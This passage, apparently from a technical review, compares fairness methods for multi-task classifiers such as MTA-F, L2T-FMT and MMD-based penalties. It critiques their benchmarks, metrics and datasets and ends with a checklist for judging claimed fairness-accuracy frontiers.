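Roy and Ntoutsi compared L2T-FMT with MTA-F, joint training without a fairness penalty, and a greedy variant that always trains on the larger loss. They used US census data with five tasks and about 1.65 million people in each of two years, and CelebA with 17 or 31 tasks. They measured unfairness by adding the gap in true positive rates to the FPR gap. They divided each task's result by that of a separate single-task model trained to be both fair and accurate, then averaged over the tasks. The table gives relative unfairness, where lower is better, with relative accuracy in brackets.

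| Method | Census, 5 tasks | CelebA by gender, 17 tasks | CelebA by age, 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 2.38 (1.06) | 2.72 (0.89) | 2.61 (0.94) |
| MTA-F | 3.52 (0.97) | 2.29 (0.95) | 1.79 (0.85) |
| Greedy variant | 1.50 (1.01) | 1.77 (0.86) | 1.72 (0.86) |
| L2T-FMT | 1.21 (1.03) | 1.51 (0.97) | 1.52 (0.95) |

On the census data, MTA-F was both less fair and less accurate than joint training with no fairness penalty. On CelebA, it reduced unfairness in both versions and improved accuracy in the one with 17 tasks. L2T-FMT was the fairest joint method in all three cases. But every unfairness figure is above 1, so on this measure none of the joint models was as fair as a set of separate fair models. A team that has the resources to run one model per task should consider training separate fair models first.

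The result for MTA-F needs some caution because Roy and Ntoutsi targeted equalized odds, while Wang and colleagues had tested the method only for equal opportunity. Roy and Ntoutsi also describe its shared penalty as computed on the non-exclusive examples, not as the remainder after subtraction. If their code matches that description, they tested something close to the simple alternative above, and the poor census result is evidence against that alternative rather than the original MTA-F.

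### Other places to intervene

Hu and colleagues leave training unchanged and correct the finished model's scores, which also lets them handle tasks that predict a number, such as income. They find each person's rank within that person's group, look up the score at that rank in every group, and average those scores, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is at the 80th percentile of a group that makes up 60% of the population. If the score at that percentile is 0.5 in their group and 0.7 in the other group, the corrected score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. The correction preserves the order of people within each group.

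On COMPAS, the correction cut the racial difference in predicted reoffending from 0.289 to 0.052. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.742 to 0.727. For violent reoffending, the difference fell by a similar amount but the AUC fell more, from 0.686 to 0.649. The correction targets demographic parity and requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so it wouldn't suit the products that Prost and Beutel had in mind. Hu and colleagues didn't compare it with MTA-F.

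Other researchers have kept the fairness penalties in training and studied where they fail. *FairBranch* (2023) addresses "bias transfer", in which the fairness gradients of different tasks conflict, so making one task fairer can make another less fair. Its method has tasks with similar parameters share a branch of the network and corrects conflicting fairness gradients. In the paper's experiments, this beat many existing multi-task methods on both fairness and accuracy.

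In *FairMT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue that if a method constrains only the shared layers, each head can bring the bias back. This criticism partly applies to MTA-F, whose heads receive no penalty for shared negatives. The method in *FairMT* sends fairness gradients to both the heads and the shared layers, and concentrates on the tasks with the largest gaps.

They also want to stop models from closing a gap by treating the better-off group worse. For false positives, their penalty is the square of the amount by which the worst group's rate exceeds the best group's. With two groups, this is the squared gap between their false positive rates. The penalty protects the better-off group only if training treats that group's rate as a fixed target, which the definition doesn't specify.

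On CelebA with 29 tasks, their model was 88.1% accurate and had an equalized-odds gap between men and women of 6.4 percentage points. A standard multi-task method with no fairness penalty was 87.7% accurate and had a gap of 22.5 points. They built their own combined baselines, saying that no comparable approach existed. They don't cite MTA-F or test against it, so their results can't show whether the newer method is better.

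Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, don't cite or test it either. They study individual fairness, which requires similar cases to get similar predictions, without reference to demographic groups. An audit measures how far predictions differ beyond some tolerance. Ding and colleagues noticed that researchers often derive the tolerance from each model's own internal distances, so a model can look fairer because its distances are larger. On hospital data, the tolerances of four methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. On a second hospital dataset, one method moved from last of seven to first when every method was given the same tolerance.

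On photographs of indoor scenes, their own training method reduced the measured bias to 0.006, compared with 0.214 for the best rival. On the second hospital dataset, it came fifth of seven. It is also unclear how much the measure has to do with fairness, because the audit compares one case's score on one task with another case's score on a different task, and pairs the cases at random, whether or not they are similar.

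## Judging whether a method improves the trade-off

Prost et al. and Wang et al. each concluded that their method gives a better Pareto frontier. To support this, both teams trained many models with different penalty weights and checked which method's best models were both more accurate and more even across groups.

### MMD against correlation on Adult

Prost and colleagues drew their frontier on the Adult census data, with income above $50,000 as the positive label and sex as the group. They trained a network with one hidden layer using each of three penalties: correlation, MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and MMD with a Laplace kernel. For each value of λ, they averaged the accuracy and the FPR gap over 20 training runs.

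At small values of λ, the penalties did about equally well. As λ grew, the correlation penalty cut the gap from 0.14 to 0.02 but no further, and accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. MMD reached a gap below 0.01 with accuracy still above 83%. (Elsewhere in the paper the untreated network has a gap of 0.12 and an accuracy of 84.5%, a discrepancy too small to change the comparison.)

Prost and colleagues did not include the simplest baseline, a classifier that predicts low income for everyone. It would be about 76% accurate, because about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. It never makes a false positive, so its gap is zero. It therefore does better on both measures than the correlation model with 65% accuracy and a gap of 0.02.

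MMD passes this test. The untreated network is 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the constant classifier, and the MMD model keeps at least 7 of those points while removing more than 90% of the gap. It also does better than a random mix of the untreated network and the constant classifier. If a team used the untreated network for a random twelfth of people and predicted low income for the rest, the gap would fall from 0.12 to 0.01, but accuracy would be only about 76.7%.

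The formula for correlation may explain why the correlation penalty can do worse than a constant prediction. If training moves every score halfway toward a common value, the difference between the groups' means halves, but so does the standard deviation, so the correlation stays the same. MMD shrinks when the scores move closer together, so a very large λ pushes the model toward a constant prediction at worst. This is a conjecture, as Prost and colleagues don't explain the fall to 65%.

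Prost and colleagues give good evidence that MMD beats the correlation penalty, but it comes from one public dataset and one small network. Their frontier comparison included no other family of methods, such as adversarial training or separate thresholds for each group. MMD also had a small advantage in tuning, because they chose its kernel length after studying how different lengths affected the results, while the correlation penalty has no such setting.

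### What a sweep of λ can miss

A frontier drawn by varying λ may be incomplete. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) points out that almost all fairness methods that act during training minimize a weighted sum of error and unfairness. Minimizing such a sum can find only the points on the frontier's convex hull, so it misses any non-convex stretch.

Suppose three models are available:

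| Model | Error | FPR gap | Error + λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.10λ |
| B | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.16 + 0.06λ |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

No model dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. But B has a lower sum than A only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below about 0.67, so no value of λ gives B the lowest sum.

Wei and Niethammer instead minimize the larger of two weighted shortfalls, which measure how far the error and the gap are from their best available values. Here the best error is 0.10 and the best gap is 0. With equal weights, the larger shortfall is 0.10 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.10 for C, so this rule selects B. In principle, the rule can find any point on the frontier, given the right weights.

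The omission matters less to a team willing to randomize. Using C for a random 60% of cases and A for the rest gives an error of 0.16 and a gap of 0.04, which is better than B. But many teams would not want to pick at random which model they use to assess a person.

Wei and Niethammer also warn that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of similar models. A method can then appear unable to reach part of the frontier only because nobody has tried the right weight. They spaced their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and suggest repeating the sweep on several splits of the data.

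### Averaging over tasks

With two tasks, the frontier has four dimensions and is hard to plot or compare. Looking only at accuracy isn't a solution, as the 10,000 joint models trained on Adult suggest. Wang and colleagues therefore reduced the measures to two averages:

ARFG = (1/T) Σ (FPR gap on task t) / (single-task FPR gap on task t)

ARE = (1/T) Σ (error on task t) / (single-task error on task t)

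T is the number of tasks. The single-task values come from separate models with the same architecture and no fairness penalty. An ARFG below 1 means that the gaps are smaller, on average and in relative terms, than those of the separate models.

Wang and colleagues illustrate ARE by comparing two invented joint models with separate models whose errors on the two tasks are 0.40 and 0.04. The first joint model has errors of 0.40 and 0.02, so its ARE is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The second has errors of 0.38 and 0.04, so its ARE is (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.975. Both have a plain average error of 0.21, but Wang and colleagues prefer the first model because it halves the error on the second task.

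That preference is debatable. Both models avoid two mistakes per 100 cases, but ARE gives ten times as much weight to a mistake on the second task because mistakes there were rarer to begin with. If each mistake harms someone about equally, the plain average is the better measure.

ARFG has the same property, and it can hide an increase in the average gap. On CelebA, joint training made the gap for "attractive" about 1.048 times as large and the gap for "smiling" about 0.945 times as large, which gives an ARFG of 0.996. By that measure the joint model is very slightly fairer, although the average gap rose from 0.143 to 0.149. Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, which uses only their published gaps.

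The ratio also becomes unstable when the single-task gap is close to zero, since an increase of 0.001 doubles a gap of 0.001. ARFG does at least divide every method's gaps by the same baseline.

### What MTA-F achieved

Wang and colleagues compared MTA-F with joint training that used either no fairness penalty or one penalty per task. They used three datasets with two tasks each, and grouped people by sex. On Adult, the models predicted income and capital gains. On German Credit, they predicted whether a loan was good and whether the amount was high. On data about law students, they predicted whether a student passed the bar exam and whether the student had high first-year grades. The table gives ARFG, with ARE in brackets, and lower is better for both.

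| Dataset | No penalty | One penalty per task | MTA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3444 (1.1040) | 0.0871 (1.1032) | 0.0437 (1.0820) |
| German Credit | 0.1336 (0.8367) | 0.0999 (0.8356) | 0.0364 (0.8264) |
| Law school | 0.3497 (0.9778) | 0.1126 (0.9864) | 0.0310 (0.9731) |

MTA-F had the best value in every comparison. Compared with using one penalty per task, it cut ARFG by half on Adult and by more than 60% on the other two datasets, with slightly lower error on all three.

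MTA-F has two more settings than its rivals, so it could have performed better merely because Wang and colleagues searched harder for good values. To prevent this, they gave every method the same budget of 50,000 tuning runs. They then trained 20,000 models per method, varying the task weights and, where the method had them, the fairness weights.

The improvements were small in absolute terms. On Adult, replacing the separate penalty for each task with MTA-F lowered the income gap from 0.0186 to 0.0083 and the capital-gains gap from 0.0020 to 0.0016. On the law school data, the bar exam gap fell from 0.0119 to 0.0015, and the gap for grades was already below 0.001.

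Wang and colleagues used MMD as the penalty on Adult, the FPR gap on German Credit and correlation on the law school data. This suggests that MTA-F works with several penalties, but they tested each on only one dataset.

### Problems with the multi-task evidence

The table compares one model per method. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the frontier model whose ARE was closest to the middle of the range. This explains how a model without any fairness penalty could reach an ARFG of 0.34 on Adult, when ordinary joint training with equal task weights gives about 1.06. That model is a poor reference point because few teams would deploy it, since its income error was 19.1%, against 16.6% with equal weights. MTA-F also does better on the full frontiers, which are better evidence.

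Wang and colleagues also used test data to pick the frontier models from the 20,000 runs, and they describe no separate validation set. The frontier results will therefore partly reflect luck. Luck could help all three methods equally, but it makes small differences between them unreliable.

This is worst on German Credit, where the test set contains 200 people. MTA-F's error on the loan task was 20.0%, against 20.5% without a penalty, a difference of one person. Its FPR gaps were 0.0033 and 0.0034. Even if all 200 people had negative labels and half were women, one changed decision would move the gap by 0.01, about three times its reported size.

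The German Credit figures for one penalty per task are also inconsistent. ARFG is a weighted sum of the two tasks' gaps, with the same weights for every method. With one penalty per task, the gap was 5.9 times as large as without a penalty on the loan task (0.0879 against 0.0150) and 0.82 times as large on the other task (0.0069 against 0.0084). ARFG must therefore be at least 0.82 times as large, but the published values give a ratio of 0.75, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The law school training and test sets also add up to 26,551 students, while the stated total is 21,790.

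The capital gains results on Adult raise a more serious doubt. About 8.3% of the people in the public files have any capital gains, so predicting "none" for everyone gives an error of about 8.3% and a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues report errors between 13% and 14% on this task for every method, including the separate single-task model. If the task is as they describe it, the constant prediction beats every method on both measures.

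The problem also affects the averages. A model that always predicts low income and no capital gains has errors of about 24% and 8.3%. Dividing by the single-task errors of 16.59% and 13.13% gives ratios of about 1.45 and 0.63, so the ARE is about 1.04 and the ARFG is 0. MTA-F's values are 1.08 and 0.04, so this useless model does better on both measures. The labels or the decision threshold in the experiment may differ from the description, or training on the capital-gains task may have gone wrong. Wang and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, the Adult result is weak evidence for MTA-F.

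Roy and Ntoutsi's outside test, in which MTA-F did worse than no penalty on census data, is inconclusive. They divided by the results of single-task models already trained to be fair, whereas ARFG divides by the results of untreated models. Their values above 1 are therefore compatible with an ARFG well below 1.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Neither paper compares its method with setting a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more elaborate methods can beat this approach. They identified two common mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers often started from different base models, so a method could win because its base model was better. Researchers also compared thresholds that made error rates exactly equal with methods that allowed some gap, which makes accuracy easier to preserve.

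Their remedy for the first mistake is "unprocessing". Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.10, and a model trained for fairness is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.02, so neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing keeps the fair model's scores but sets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If that raises its accuracy only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds to reduce its gap to 0.02 should then give accuracy at least as high as the fair model's. For the second mistake, they wrote a procedure that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

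Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 test scenarios, using data from two large US surveys. The models included boosted decision trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone or with one of five fairness methods. In each scenario, they picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed predictions on validation data, adjusted its thresholds by group, and measured the results on separate test data. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of fairness gap, within the margin of error. They defined fairness as equalized odds, across four racial groups in the five main prediction tasks and across only the two largest groups when they repeated those tasks.

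In three of the five main prediction tasks, the best starting model came from a fairness method, which apparently produced more accurate scores. But one of the better fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

This is the strongest challenge to claims of better frontiers, but it has limited bearing on MinDiff. Cruz and Hardt did not test MMD, the correlation penalty or MTA-F, and they used only tabular data. Their thresholds also require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, a requirement MinDiff was designed to avoid. Veldanda and colleagues found that, on images, a large network did better with MinDiff, early stopping and separate thresholds than with separate thresholds alone. A team with tabular data and known groups should start with thresholds. For other teams, the best starting point is still an open question.

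Other comparisons are more favorable to penalties. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with three established ones on four tabular datasets, using demographic parity. One test on Adult made one group only 5% of the training data and compared accuracy at the same level of fairness over five repetitions. A penalty on the difference in mean scores averaged 83.6% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while adversarial training averaged 81.9% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The larger variation supports Prost and Beutel's complaint that adversarial training is unstable.

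The same study shows the weakness of matching only the means. Among married people in Dutch census data, the penalty left a difference of 0.164 between men's and women's mean scores, but a difference of 0.372 between the shares of men and women who received the positive prediction. Kim and colleagues did not include MMD in this comparison.

Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, provide evidence for MMD and a way to improve it. The usual estimate of MMD from a small batch is too high on average. With the formula that Prost and colleagues use, the reason is that each score is also compared with itself. If two groups have identical score distributions and the average similarity between two random scores is κ, the expected penalty is

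(1/m + 1/n)(1 − κ)

where m and n are the numbers of examples from each group in the batch. With 10 examples from each group and κ at 0.5, the penalty averages 0.1 when it should be zero. Training can reduce it by pushing all scores together, which may cost accuracy for no gain in fairness.

Rychener and colleagues derived a correction for both the penalty and the ordinary loss. In their experiments, the corrected methods gave better trade-offs than leading alternatives, sometimes with far less computing time. The researchers concentrated on demographic parity, so the result may not hold for FPR gaps.

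### Old and flawed datasets

Much of this evidence depends on a few old datasets. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Adult, German Credit and COMPAS have become the standard benchmarks for fair classification despite their known problems.

Adult comes from the 1994 census. *Retiring Adult* (2021) argues that Adult's peculiarities, including the $50,000 cutoff, limit what researchers can conclude from it, and offers new datasets based on recent US census surveys. The new income dataset has about 1.6 million rows, compared with 49,000 in Adult. It appeared in the same month as the later of the two papers by Prost, Wang and their co-authors, so neither paper could have used it.

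German Credit is worse, and Cruz and Hardt left it out because it has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973 to 1975 and encodes personal information in a way that makes a person's sex impossible to recover. Wang and colleagues used sex as the group on this dataset, so their German Credit result is weak evidence about fairness between men and women, even apart from the small test set. Cruz and Hardt also rejected COMPAS because of measurement bias and because its inputs leak information about the label.

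### A checklist for a claimed frontier

1. Add a constant prediction to the plot, along with random blends of it and the ordinary model. A useful method should beat both.
2. Start every method from an equally good base model, or unprocess the models before comparing them.
3. Include separate thresholds for each group. Even if the product can't use them, they show what the model's scores make possible.
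4. Give every method the same tuning budget, choose models on validation data, and use the test data only for the final comparison.
5. Compare accuracy at the same gap, with margins of error. Work out how far one changed decision in the smallest group would move that gap.
6. For several tasks, read each task's error and gap before any average.
7. Repeat the comparison on recent data that resemble the intended use.
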